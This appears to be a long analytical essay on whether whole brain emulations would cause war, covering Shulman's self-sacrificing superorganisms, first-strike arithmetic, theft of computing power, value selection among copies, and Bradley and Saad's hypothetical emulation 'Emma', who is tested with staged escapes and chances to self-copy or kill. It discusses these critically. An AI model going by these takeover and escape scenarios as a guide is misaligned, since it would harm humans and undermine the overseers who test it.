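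Shulman imagined a government that controls a large share of the world's computers and scans only skilled and loyal people. It tests copies of them exhaustively, then puts some in charge of military robots and has others watch the population, so that no rebellion can succeed. A foreign attack would still mean nuclear war. Other copies work on better emulation software at a thousand or more times human speed, until the state is strong enough to extend its control to the rest of the world. Shulman expected most governments in this position to plan to disarm other countries, and to kill only as needed to stop them from developing the same technology.

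Shulman thought peace was possible, but that an arms race for a winner-take-all technology is unstable unless states agree to treaties with inspections or trust the motives of whoever is ahead. Hanson answered that emulation isn't especially winner-take-all. He said nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while firms and nations would adopt emulations as they adopt anything else that lowers costs. He thought Shulman was describing a world in which everyone fights a total war because they expect everyone else to, and asked him to imagine what people would do if they thought war unlikely. Another commenter, James Miller, replied that war is rare today mostly because it isn't profitable, and that people fight readily when it is.

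They also disagreed about secrecy. Shulman pointed out that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, but kept its secrets better from Nazi Germany. A project staffed by copies of a few dedicated people might leak even less. Hanson doubted that such copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split into factions.

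Hanson is right that most buyers of emulations would have no interest in war. But a technology that people adopt for profit can still change how much a state stands to lose by fighting.

### Workers who accept deletion

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Members of an ordinary copy clan also share an origin, but each may still want to go on living.

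Accepting deletion would make the group more productive. It could use short-lived copies like those in *The Age of Em* and start each one from a state saved when the member was working at its best. If a job required study, the group could save a new state after a copy had learned the material. Shulman thinks this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

Training offers larger gains because improvements accumulate from one round to the next. A superorganism could train a million copies in different ways, use the best performer as the template for the next round, and delete the others to free their hardware. It could also profit from the results without relying on patents. Any other developer of a better emulation would have to stop customers from copying it without permission, because unlimited copying would drive the price of the emulation's work down to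 the cost of running it. A superorganism's members would avoid excess copying because they shared its aims.

Shulman thinks some people already have views that would let them accept deletion. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people would die for a cause, and Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to give her life for her country once might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

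Where wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage could decide who survives. Suppose an ordinary emulation rents hardware for $10,000 a year and does $10,500 worth of work. A superorganism that gets three times as much work out of the same hardware can pay up to $31,500. Once bidding pushes the rent above $10,500, ordinary emulations who live on their wages can't afford to keep running.

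A government could outlaw superorganisms to protect everyone else, but its economy would then grow more slowly than those of countries that allowed them. Shulman expects some governments to drop their rules for this reason. Others might keep them and fall under the influence of a less regulated power, possibly by force. He thinks only a singleton could reliably prevent this, since it could enforce one set of rules everywhere.

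### Losing nine-tenths of the population

Shulman claims that a state of superorganisms would take much greater risks in war. Suppose two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other but lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Inhabitants who care mainly about their own survival would refuse to attack, because each would face a 90 percent chance of death. For a superorganism, Shulman writes, the loss is "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

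The survivors would have to grow tenfold to make up the loss, which takes about 3.3 doublings. If hardware and population double every four weeks, the superorganism regains its old size in about thirteen weeks. By then it has no rival and can use all the land and energy that the two powers used to share. A leadership that cared only about the group's eventual achievements might consider the war worth a thirteen-week delay.

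Backups would reduce the contrast between the two populations. Self-concerned emulations could also store copies of themselves far from any target, and would lose only their recent memories if someone restored them. But this would take hardware, and survivors on subsistence wages would have little reason to pay to restore strangers. Members of a superorganism wouldn't mind if the new hardware ran someone else. Biological humans would have no backups. If they lived near the targets, most of them would die, and growth in computing would not bring them back.

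The example also assumes that the attacker knows a tenth of its population will survive. If it instead faced an even chance of losing everything, including the saved copies and the factories, it would be trading half the world for a 50 percent chance of the whole, and on average would gain nothing. A rival can therefore deter a superorganism, but only by threatening the survival of the whole group. To do that, the rival needs weapons that a first strike can't reach, such as the missiles that nuclear powers now keep on submarines.

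A third state would change the result even more. Suppose three states start out equally strong, and one loses 90 percent of its strength destroying another. The bystander is now ten times as strong as the attacker, and if both grow at the same rate, the attacker never catches up. Even if the attacker doubles its strength every four weeks and the bystander every five, the attacker needs about 66 weeks to catch up, and the bystander can intervene at any point before then. Shulman's first strike therefore looks reckless when there are several powers, even though it makes sense when there are only two.

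### How quickly one state could pull ahead

A state might not need to strike if its economy grew large enough to overwhelm the others. Shulman points out that small differences in growth would matter far more if economies doubled every few weeks, as Hanson expects. If two countries started out equal, and one economy doubled every four weeks and the other every five, then after a year the first would have grown 8,192-fold and the second about 1,350-fold, making the first about six times as large.

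The table keeps the same proportional gap between the two countries but slows both down. The middle row uses the 18-month doubling time from Hanson's growth model.

| Faster country doubles every | Slower country doubles every | Lead after one year | Time to a sixfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 6.1 times as large | 1 year |
| 18 months | 22.5 months | 10% larger | about 19 years |
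| 12 years | 15 years | 1% larger | about 155 years |

An early start would have a similar effect. If both countries double every four weeks but one starts ten weeks before the other, it stays almost six times as large. Hanson's estimate that the leader might be about a year ahead is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a year is a very long head start if economies double every month. Growth wouldn't reach that pace immediately, though. Hanson expected it to take months or years for regulators to approve emulations and for businesses to reorganise around them.

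Even a large lead doesn't necessarily let one country disarm another. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons. The larger state would have to find and destroy its rival's weapons, or become able to shoot them down. But the lead in the first row would keep compounding, to about 37-fold after two years, and some of the growth would go into better technology. The slower state might foresee this and attack while the two were still roughly equal, since its rival couldn't credibly promise restraint later.

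Whether such gaps would open up depends partly on how research works. In a companion essay to *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman sketched a model in which emulated researchers improve the software they run on:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the total stock of research in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on what they have learned. If e rises in proportion to s, the stock of research doubles at a steady pace, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles it ten times as fast. Shulman stresses that steady doubling requires a very specific relationship between e and s. If research raises e much less than that, progress becomes very slow. If a leader obtains ten times more hardware than steady growth requires, progress becomes explosive. A government could obtain that much hardware by taking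 over the country's server farms.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Emulated researchers aren't free to the project that owns them, because the project gives up the rent they could earn. Rivals can spend their own wealth on research, and Miller added that a company with good prospects could raise the money it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that the leader would have exclusive use of the cheapest researchers and would lose much of that advantage by selling the technology. Hanson's argument works well for companies in an open market but less well for a government preparing for war, which might refuse to rent its best emulations to a rival at any price.

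### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Shulman also thinks superorganisms could make peace easier to enforce. States often refuse arms inspections because inspectors may learn things that would help an enemy attack. Emulated inspectors could avoid this problem because they can be restored to how they were before the visit, with no memory of what they saw.

Suppose two states that distrust each other are each run by copies from a different superorganism, and both agree not to develop a dangerous weapon. They send joint teams, with copies from both governments, to inspect each other's territory. The inspectors run inside a program that has publicly readable code and protects them from tampering. All of them can check the team's cameras and other sensors, and each has an independent way to alert the outside world. Their messages are public and too short to hide secret information. At the end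 of a shift, the team reverts to the state saved before the inspection. An inspector who toured a missile base therefore forgets the layout, and the inspector's government learns only whether the other side broke the treaty.

Such teams might also ease the problem of searching data centres for illegal copies. People would still have to let an inspector look into their minds, but the inspector would remember nothing afterwards.

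If more states joined the arrangement, it could grow into a singleton. Shulman imagines that there might be one monitor for every other resident. The monitors could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction and uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or they could maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictators depend on officials who age, retire and sometimes change their minds. Officials restored daily from the same file would not change, which would make either a dictatorship or a good constitution unusually secure.

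Shulman expects emulations to want a singleton if they can create one. Without one, competition could force them to adopt alterations that made them more productive but risked insanity or changed values, and space settlers might use nearly all their resources to expand faster than their rivals. He recommends selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that whatever they build reflects benevolent values.

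The inspection scheme has two weaknesses. The inspectors would have to run on computers inside the country they were inspecting, whose government might alter them or feed them false images. They would also come late, because the scheme requires copies that their own governments trust completely, and the race it is meant to restrain would start before any government had such copies.

Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) addresses the objection that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to regulate human-level software, as critics say it defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. One difference Shulman discusses clearly makes such software harder to control than nuclear weapons. A state that steals a bomb design still has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, while a state that steals an emulation needs only computers, which it probably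 already has.

### How far would loyalty stretch?

Hanson's blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* responds to Shulman's superorganism paper. Hanson accepts that groups with shared values coordinate better, but thinks such values are hard to maintain on a large scale. The parts of one brain share values closely, families less so, and species less still. Teams and firms achieve more loyalty than nations do. Shulman would need to explain why emulations could be an exception, even in groups as large as a state or a world.

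One drawback of superorganisms is lost innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If a superorganism keeps returning to a single saved copy, that copy may be the best on average at law, accounting and engineering but worse at each than a specialist. Hanson also thinks evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so adapting them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

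Hanson thinks most of the gains Shulman describes could be achieved more easily through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves against theft by other clans, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort. Hanson expects workers copied from the same highly trained original to cooperate a little better than humans do, but sees no reason for the effect to go much further.

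This is a strong reply about firms, but it applies much less to war, because no court can make one state keep its contracts with another. Hanson quotes the first-strike example only to illustrate the gains from coordination, and never says whether a superorganism's leaders would launch such a strike. His contracts could even produce some of what Shulman fears. If copies can agree in advance to a short life, an army can recruit soldiers who expect to die, even if they have no deep loyalty to a superorganism.

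A state also wouldn't need a whole population of loyal copies to start a war. A few thousand in the government and military command might be enough, and lost innovation matters less in a bodyguard or missile crew than in a research laboratory. But if the rest of the economy used the same methods, Hanson's argument implies that it would grow more slowly. The state most willing to accept enormous losses might then be one that was falling behind, which would give it a reason to strike early.

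### If computing power is easy to steal

In 1994, Hanson left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Eckersley and Sandberg make that question central in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They ask it about computer security because they think emulation is more dangerous if processing time is easy to steal.

Theft matters because an emulation society's workers and soldiers would all run on its computers. Suppose two states each have enough hardware to run a million emulations. If one bombs a tenth of the other's data centres, it leads by 1 million to 900,000. If it hacks them instead and runs its own emulations on them, it leads by 1.1 million to 900,000, and the extra 100,000 can join the attack. If it takes a tenth of the other side's remaining hardware in each of ten rounds, it ends with about 1.65 million emulations against 350,000. If each round took the attackers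 a week of work as they experienced it, they could finish all ten in under two hours by running at 1,000 times human speed.

A remote attack could leave the hardware that runs emulations intact, cause few deaths on the attacker's side and be difficult to trace. Conquest by bombs or troops is less tempting because it destroys much of what the attacker wants. Since either state could launch a remote attack first, both would have reason to do so even if both preferred peace.

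A science fiction forum thread about the paper, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, mentions a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins". The poster adds that if highly capable AI exists before emulations do, it could probably hack or enslave them easily. This is only a forum comment, but AI is now likely to arrive first, so states may be able to use it to attack emulations as soon as they exist. States could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

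In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley called it technically feasible to build computers that keep data encrypted at every level. Nobody built them because they were less convenient to work with. Cloud companies often encrypted data in transit but processed it unencrypted on their servers. An emulation on such a server would be exposed to whoever controlled the machine. Emulations would have far more reason than today's customers to accept the inconvenience of secure computers, but competition would discourage them from doing so. If security used up a tenth of an emulation's computing time, an unprotected rival could undercut it.

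Computer security also affects whether scientists should publish their methods. If the computers running emulations can be kept secure, Eckersley and Sandberg think open technology would make emulation safer. One likely reason is that no state could stay far ahead by keeping the method secret, so the ten-week head start in the growth example would shrink or disappear. If the computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may make things worse, since anyone who could steal computing time would also know how to use it to run emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that security is achievable, so they tentatively favour open science and free software.

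### Would an earlier start be safer?

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest an early start on slower processors. They also suggest, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The initial population of emulations would then be larger. It might also be more varied, which would make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

How much warning governments get depends on the order in which the technologies mature, a point that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, credits to Bostrom. If everything is ready except cheap hardware, people can watch the price fall and estimate when emulations will become affordable. If only a good model of the brain is missing, one discovery could allow existing data centres to run a new population of emulations. Sandberg later built a simple simulation of when emulation might arrive and how quickly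 it could mature, with sufficient computing power as one of the conditions.

A human emulation completed today would have little military effect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one could run at up to about five times human speed and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175 million to $700 million a year. If, as estimated, all the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations, a state that seized half the chips would get about 1,000 advisers at that cost. Other states would have years to respond before anyone could run an army of emulations.

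But nobody can complete a human emulation today, and computing power is growing in the meantime. If the first one arrives in 2048 and hardware prices halve every two years until then, the cost of running it will fall about 2,000-fold, to between $86,000 and $342,000 a year. If the world's stock of computing power doubles every two years, it could run about four million emulations by then, or more than eight billion if it doubles every year. These are rough extrapolations, not forecasts, but in either case a large state with a working model could immediately create a huge emulated workforce by taking computers away from other tasks.

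Eckersley and Sandberg therefore seem right about the direction of the effect. On the same assumptions, if emulation arrived five years earlier, 6 to 32 times less computing power would be available to run it. But companies are building that computing power for AI, and brain researchers are unlikely to slow them down. The only way to have emulation arrive when less hardware is available is to speed up the scanning and modelling of brains.

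A faster programme could cause more instability than it prevented if it also brought forward dangerous AI. The LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against emulation research. One contributor to the discussion wants to delay AGI as long as possible and opposes neuroscience that erodes "the security-through-obscurity that we currently enjoy" for the human brain. The worry is that AI developers could use what neuroscientists learn about how brains work long before anyone could emulate a person. Publishing those findings openly would make this easier.

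AI could also make emulations less disruptive when they arrived. If armies already relied on AI for planning, research and the control of weapons, a few million emulated staff officers might add little, and the computers they needed might already be doing more useful military work. The military balance could still shift suddenly, but AI would be the main cause.

### A few dense cities

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, points out in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that although individual emulations would be hard to kill, their population would be easy to attack. If they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, "just a few big bombs" could destroy everyone. Emulations might handle dangers such as nuclear weapons and global warming better than humans do, but Baum thinks this new vulnerability could outweigh that benefit.

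Backups stored far from the city would protect the emulations themselves, but the hardware would be much harder to protect. If a tenth of the hardware survived, an economy that doubled every four weeks could replace the rest in about thirteen weeks. If only a thousandth survived, recovery would take about ten doublings, or forty weeks, and a rival that had escaped damage could easily prevent it. If no factories survived, the copies would remain in storage until somebody else chose to run them.

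Hanson's *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that emulation cities will be toxic to ordinary humans. A human government could then bomb one without killing many biological people. If that government didn't regard emulations as people, it might find such an attack much easier to justify than one on a human city.

Speed would help emulated leaders avoid some mistakes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a human president has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. At 1,000 times human speed, that half-hour would feel like about three weeks, and emulated leaders could check the warning, contact the other side and argue about what to do. Human leaders facing emulated ones would be at a severe disadvantage, since a week of talks would give the other side 19 subjective years to plan.

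A government could reduce the danger from bombs by spreading its emulations out, but they would then work together more slowly. Emulations that moved from 15 to 1,500 kilometres apart would have to slow down from 1,000 times human speed to ten times to keep talking without a noticeable delay. A state that dispersed its emulations would therefore fall behind a neighbour that kept them all in one city.

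## Would emulations keep human motives?

Hanson hopes emulations would leave biological humans alone, and Caplan fears they would not, but both assume emulations would want roughly what people want. If their motives changed, emulations might lose the sympathy that helps keep the peace, the resentment and group loyalty that help start wars, or both. In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks an emulation would probably start with motives like those of the person it copies, but isn't sure they would last in a "weird, alien digital environment". People can be selfish and cruel, so even an emulation whose motives never changed might not be safe.

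The motives of a whole population can change even if no individual does, because employers would copy some people far more than others.

### Whose brains employers would copy

According to Reason, Hanson thinks that scanning a few hundred to a thousand people would supply all the variety in values and productivity the economy needs. These people would be far from representative of humanity, since Hanson expects the first to be high earners who volunteer at the peak of their careers, followed soon by the most promising young children. An emulation copied from a six-year-old would remember little of life among humans, so it would probably feel less attached to them than one copied from an adult.

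With so few originals, one bad choice could matter a lot. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *My Caplan Turing Test* puts psychopaths at about 1 percent of the population. If employers chose 300 originals without regard to character, the chance of choosing no psychopaths would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. In a population of ten billion emulations, the average original would have about 33 million copies. But examining 300 people thoroughly is much easier than examining a whole society.

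Caplan expects employers to choose docile people to copy. Docile slaves are more profitable, he argues, because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", but an owner of emulations can choose to copy the brain of someone who is already obedient. Caplan therefore sees "little reason to fear organized rebellion". He expects extreme obedience. According to Overcoming Bias, when he checked five pages of *The Age of Em* for accuracy, he objected that emulations would form groups only on command, never disagree with each other, and be upset only by disappointing their masters.

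Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would value docility this highly only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would be a reason to use free workers. He adds that docility doesn't describe today's most productive workers well. Personality research groups it with passivity, which is linked to agreeableness but more strongly to neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a quick review of the literature on slavery in which Hanson found no data on docility among slaves. The blogger Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of the review's statements "simply wrong".

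Caplan told Hanson that the whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated", and that no standard academic theory predicts this, as Overcoming Bias reports. He is right that there is no such theory, and who gets emulated probably varies by job. A firm might want docile copies to process invoices and ambitious ones to run the business. The docile copies would be unlikely to revolt on their own. But they would obey even a manager who wanted to seize human property, so their docility makes humans safer only if the people or emulations giving the orders are also safe.

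### How 1 percent could become the majority

Selection would continue after employers made their first choices, because some emulations would multiply faster than others. Among humans, this kind of selection is slow. Hanson points out that the last few centuries of rising wealth cover only about a dozen generations. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a tiny minority. Selection could be faster among emulations, because a copy needs no childhood and starts with exactly the same values as the original, while a child may reject its parents' values.

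Suppose that 1 percent of emulations agree to another copy whenever the copy could just cover its costs, so their number doubles every week. The other 99 percent hold out for better pay and double every two weeks. After t weeks, the first group's share of the population is

0.01 × 2^t / (0.01 × 2^t + 0.99 × 2^(t/2))

| Weeks | Share of the fast-growing group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 24% |
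| 15 | 65% |
| 20 | 91% |

After 20 weeks the typical emulation has different values, although no emulation has changed its own values. Factories might not be able to make hardware this quickly, but the first group could still gain by outbidding the second for the available hardware.

Smaller differences in growth rate take much longer to matter. If the 1 percent doubled every four weeks and the rest every five, the 1 percent would need about 133 weeks to become half the population, longer than the one or two years Hanson estimates for the whole era. Selection would quickly spread a willingness to live on low wages, because that determines whether a copy exists at all, but it might hardly affect subtler traits.

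Hanson therefore expects the typical emulation to value life even when it is hard or short. Investors could speed up the change by lending to capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values, who would be most likely to repay. Hanson expects that emulations who copied themselves just for company would become numerous for a while but then run short of money. In the long run, selection would favour whatever earned the most wealth to spend on new copies. The winners would still rest when it made them more productive, but would give up other comforts.

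They would also take more risks with individual copies. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $15,000, and otherwise fails and loses its hardware. Ten copies would cost $10,000 and earn $15,000 on average. An emulation who thinks of a copy's deletion as death may refuse this bet, while one who thinks of it as forgetting a party will accept and multiply. But a lineage that kept betting everything at once would eventually be wiped out. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that selection would favour values roughly logarithmic in short-term returns, which would make losing everything unacceptable. Such a lineage might risk a thousand copies on a theft or a raid, but would avoid a war that could destroy all its copies.

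Selection of this kind would make some conflicts less likely, because emulations who were glad to exist on low pay would have less reason to revolt over wages or deletion. But competition might also remove sympathy for humans. A lineage that spent a tenth of its income on supporting retired humans would have less to spend on copies than one that spent nothing. Without that sympathy, emulations might still respect human property because they needed the same courts and banks as humans.

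### What else competition might remove

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what would happen if this competition never stopped. In Shulman's summary, happiness, humour and even conscious experience could largely disappear. Humans enjoy play, art and friendship perhaps because these helped their ancestors survive and find mates. Bostrom worries that they may not help anyone compete in a future economy, where the most successful minds might do nothing but work, or might be assemblies of specialised programs that feel nothing. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quoted by Overcoming Bias, likewise expects technology to bring new opportunities "to throw values under the bus" for a competitive advantage.

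Hanson and Bostrom describe different amounts of change. An employer who chooses a person to copy for their skill at contract law also gets their sense of humour. The copy may have little time for jokes, but it can still enjoy them. Removing that enjoyment would require altering the mind or replacing parts of it, so Bostrom's outcome depends on whether anyone learns to edit emulations.

A population edited in this way would feel neither hatred nor pity for humans. It would leave them alone only if it stood to lose more than it gained by attacking them.

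### Experiments on copies

If engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces ambition or compassion, they couldn't simply reduce either one. Robin Hanson thinks the age of emulations would end once people could change minds substantially, for example by merging two copies into one.

Trial and error could achieve a good deal before then. Hanson mentions that experimenters could use the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and rerun each experiment from the same starting point. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects people's values vary enough to make it unnecessary. Shulman gives trial and error a larger role. Developers could train copies in different ways and change the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. Most changes would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

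Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 copies of an emulated accountant and gives each a different random change. Nearly all of them get worse, but one works 1 percent better. The laboratory deletes the rest, copies the best one and repeats the process. If each round needs one subjective month of testing, it takes 43 minutes at 1,000 times human speed, and a hundred rounds take three days. If every round added another 1 percent, the accountant's output would be 2.7 times the original. Real gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out, but the laboratory could make progress without understanding why the changes worked.

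Such a laboratory might also remove compassion accidentally. If it tests only accounting, a change that improves concentration but weakens concern for others will pass. A month-long test would also miss changes of character that take ten years to appear. Testing each round for ten subjective years would lengthen the programme from three days to a year, and a laboratory this careful might go out of business before it finished.

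Developers could use the same technique to make emulations gentler. Editing could make conflict more or less likely, depending on what they tested for. Customers would pay for output, and nobody can easily measure how an emulation would treat humans if it had power over them, so commercial editing would probably increase the danger. It could prevent some revolts by removing resentment, but it could also produce minds with no scruples about obeying an order to attack.

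### Great speed, long lives and power over others

An unedited emulation's motives could still change because of how it lived. Nobody has lived for 300 years, so there is no evidence about what such a life does to a person's loyalties. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that emulations might go mad "in some now unknown way" after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years. It also suggests that differences in speed, body and experience could create steep social hierarchies in which some emulations are "gods" compared with others. Emulations with that much power might stop seeing others as equals, including biological humans, who would be the slowest of all.

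Emulations might also find it harder to trust each other. Humans often unconsciously notice signs of deception in a face, but emulations might have more conscious control over their expressions. If emulations couldn't tell honest promises from false ones, they would have more reason to prepare for betrayal.

Copies of the same person might change in different directions. Hanson says that identical twins who live together differ more from each other than twins reared apart, and he expects a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different, including in its values. This makes a whole copy clan less likely to join a plot, but it also makes it more likely that some members would become hostile. If one emulation in a million became hostile, a population of ten billion would contain 10,000 hostile emulations. They would be a problem for the police, but not a rival army unless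 they controlled weapons or persuaded others to join them.

Restarting workers from saved originals would slow changes in their motives, but it works best for jobs where experience matters little. A chief executive or general restarted from an old file would lose years of knowledge about rivals and colleagues. Notes could replace some of it, but probably not a sense of whom to trust. Leaders would therefore have the strongest reasons to keep running instead of restarting, so the most powerful emulations might also drift furthest from ordinary human motives.

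Restoring old files would also not stop selection. If the most ruthless original earned the most, employers would make more copies from that file, even if they preserved it faithfully.

### Incomplete copies and AI based on the brain

All of this assumes that emulations begin as faithful copies. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, accepts that a good enough emulation could keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thinks cruder methods would probably work first and yield "a distorted human-ish mind".

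The worst failures would be obvious. Hanson expects emulations that get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions, to go mad or attempt suicide. A copy that did its job well but lacked some of the original's patience or concern for others would be more dangerous. Developers would first find the faults that interfered with work, because customers would complain about them. Another reader commenting on *My Caplan Turing Test* thinks incomplete emulations would become useful well before complete ones, and that machine-like versions would be easier to sell because they would raise fewer ethical worries. There might be few jobs left for complete emulations by the time anyone could make them.

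Researchers might also use machine learning to fill in for the learning rules they can't yet measure in a living brain, training the substitute until the whole model behaved usefully. It is easier to find a rule that works than the one the human brain uses. Critics of emulation research argue that the result could resemble the original for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else as it learned by nonhuman rules. This objection is strong because an emulation can pass any short test of likeness and still have learning rules that lead it away from human motives.

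Bostrom also expects brain research to help people build "neuromorphic" AI before it produces even a crude emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. He considers this an undesirable way to reach advanced AI, because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. The critics conclude that emulation research does harm until it is almost finished, because only a nearly complete emulation would keep human motives. Secrecy might help, but leaks would be hard to prevent for many years in a project large enough to emulate a person.

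The critics are probably right that useful fragments would come first, but how much harm they would do is less clear. AI companies have already built very capable general-purpose models with little help from detailed brain maps, so a new discovery about neurons would have to add a great deal to change the overall danger. 80,000 Hours also warns that completing emulation first might not help much, since society would still have to survive a second dangerous transition when more capable AI arrived.

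Neither Hanson's hope nor Caplan's fear applies well to minds that are only partly human. Such minds might lack any desire for revenge or tribal loyalty, but they might also lack a conscience. Humans would have to rely on protections, such as the threat of punishment, that work on any mind that can foresee the consequences of an attack.

### Laws against change, and the ethics of making minds safe

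Governments could try to keep emulations human by banning experiments on them and requiring developers to show that each copy was faithful. The first volunteers would probably support such laws to protect their copies. But the laws would be hard to enforce because developers could hide copies, and a laboratory that secretly broke the law could sell the resulting workers as ordinary ones. A ban on editing also wouldn't prevent selection, so a law meant to limit selection would have to restrict how many copies each original could have.

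People who worry about safety may want to alter emulations, because some human minds are cruel and power-hungry. One response is Shulman's plan to select and test the first emulations for benevolence, but Bradley and Saad argue that making minds safe in this way could seriously wrong them.

In one hypothetical example, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma in 2080 by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first she is barely coherent. When she can think clearly, the company tricks her into believing she has escaped and gives her false opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. Each time she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also makes her anxious or afraid when she has unwelcome thoughts, and strongly averse to reflecting on her own values. Then it sells copies of her, with special editions for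 armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They argue that anyone trying to make a human-like mind safe could easily commit each of these wrongs, and would have to avoid or justify them all. They don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten.

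Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify harming Emma by giving her a pleasant life. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by having once supported her pay rise. And pleasure for the Emma who survives doesn't help the versions that the company deleted. The company might also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

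A third defence is that the company could design Emma to welcome her treatment. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully plunges into the Sun because it was designed to want this above all else. Whether anyone should build such a spacecraft is already doubtful, and Emma's case is worse because her makers can't write her values in from the start. They would have to manipulate her before she could agree to it. She also couldn't give informed consent, because the tests work only if she doesn't know what is happening.

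Bradley and Saad would delay creating such minds until somebody has solved these problems. They think ethical methods may be possible, and they don't recommend releasing untested emulations in the meantime. Delay could be hard if rivals refused to wait. The wrongs done to emulations could also make them more dangerous. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company only "mostly" removes Emma's tendency to turn against human interests under stress. If a copy learned what had happened to earlier versions, she would have as strong a grievance as any slave, and after so many staged escapes she would have little reason to believe a human promise. Altering minds would therefore make conflict less likely if it worked completely, but an alteration that almost worked could increase the risk.

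Choosing the originals carefully would involve fewer of these wrongs. A developer could look for volunteers who had treated people well when they had power over them, tell them the truth about the life their copies would lead, and leave the copies' minds unaltered. These copies would probably be better neighbours than copies of people chosen at random, but they would remain the majority only if less scrupulous emulations could not multiply faster.

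## Does living and trading together prevent violence between groups?

Hanson expects emulations who live and work among biological humans to leave them in peace. Caplan, writing on his blog Bet On It, expects emulations to develop a "radically separate identity and social network" within a few of their own generations, and then perhaps to turn on biological humans, a rich minority that does nothing for them. Both forecasts are consistent with human motives, and the only direct evidence comes from human groups that differ in religion, language or ancestry.

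### How often groups that could fight do so

Much of the research on ethnic violence looks only at places where fighting broke out, which makes violence seem more common than it is. The political scientists Fearon and Laitin point out in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) that peaceful and even cooperative relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), they compared countries since the Second World War and found that, after allowing for income per head, more diverse countries were no more likely to have significant civil violence. Hanson's point about short and tall people therefore holds for many groups with much clearer boundaries.

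In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) followed politically active ethnic groups around the world from 1991 to 2005. Across 6,438 group-years (each one group observed for one year), they counted 52 cases of a group entering a new civil war, a rough base rate of 0.8 percent a year. Roughly nine in ten groups entered no new war in the whole period.

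But a risk of 0.8 percent a year adds up to about 18 percent over 25 years and 56 percent over a century, so Caplan's assumption of 0.5 percent per generation looks low. The comparison is loose, because a few groups, such as the Chechens in Russia, fought twice and raised the average, and because a rebellion against a state differs from a majority robbing a minority. At 1,000 times human speed, a century passes in about five weeks, so a low annual risk is much less reassuring for humans if emulations fight as often per subjective year as people do per calendar year.

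### Who punishes the culprit

Fearon and Laitin argue that groups usually live in peace because of how they handle quarrels between individuals. In some places, if a man from one group robs a shopkeeper from another, the shopkeeper's friends leave the matter alone because they correctly expect the robber's own group to find and punish him. In other places, everyone expects such a quarrel to draw in both groups quickly, and the fear of this stops most people from starting one.

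Copy clans could be very good at policing their own members, since each copy's reputation would depend on how the others behave. Hanson suggests in a footnote that courts could hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does. If the penalty were a fine, the clan could insure against it, and insurers would charge more to clans that didn't watch their members.

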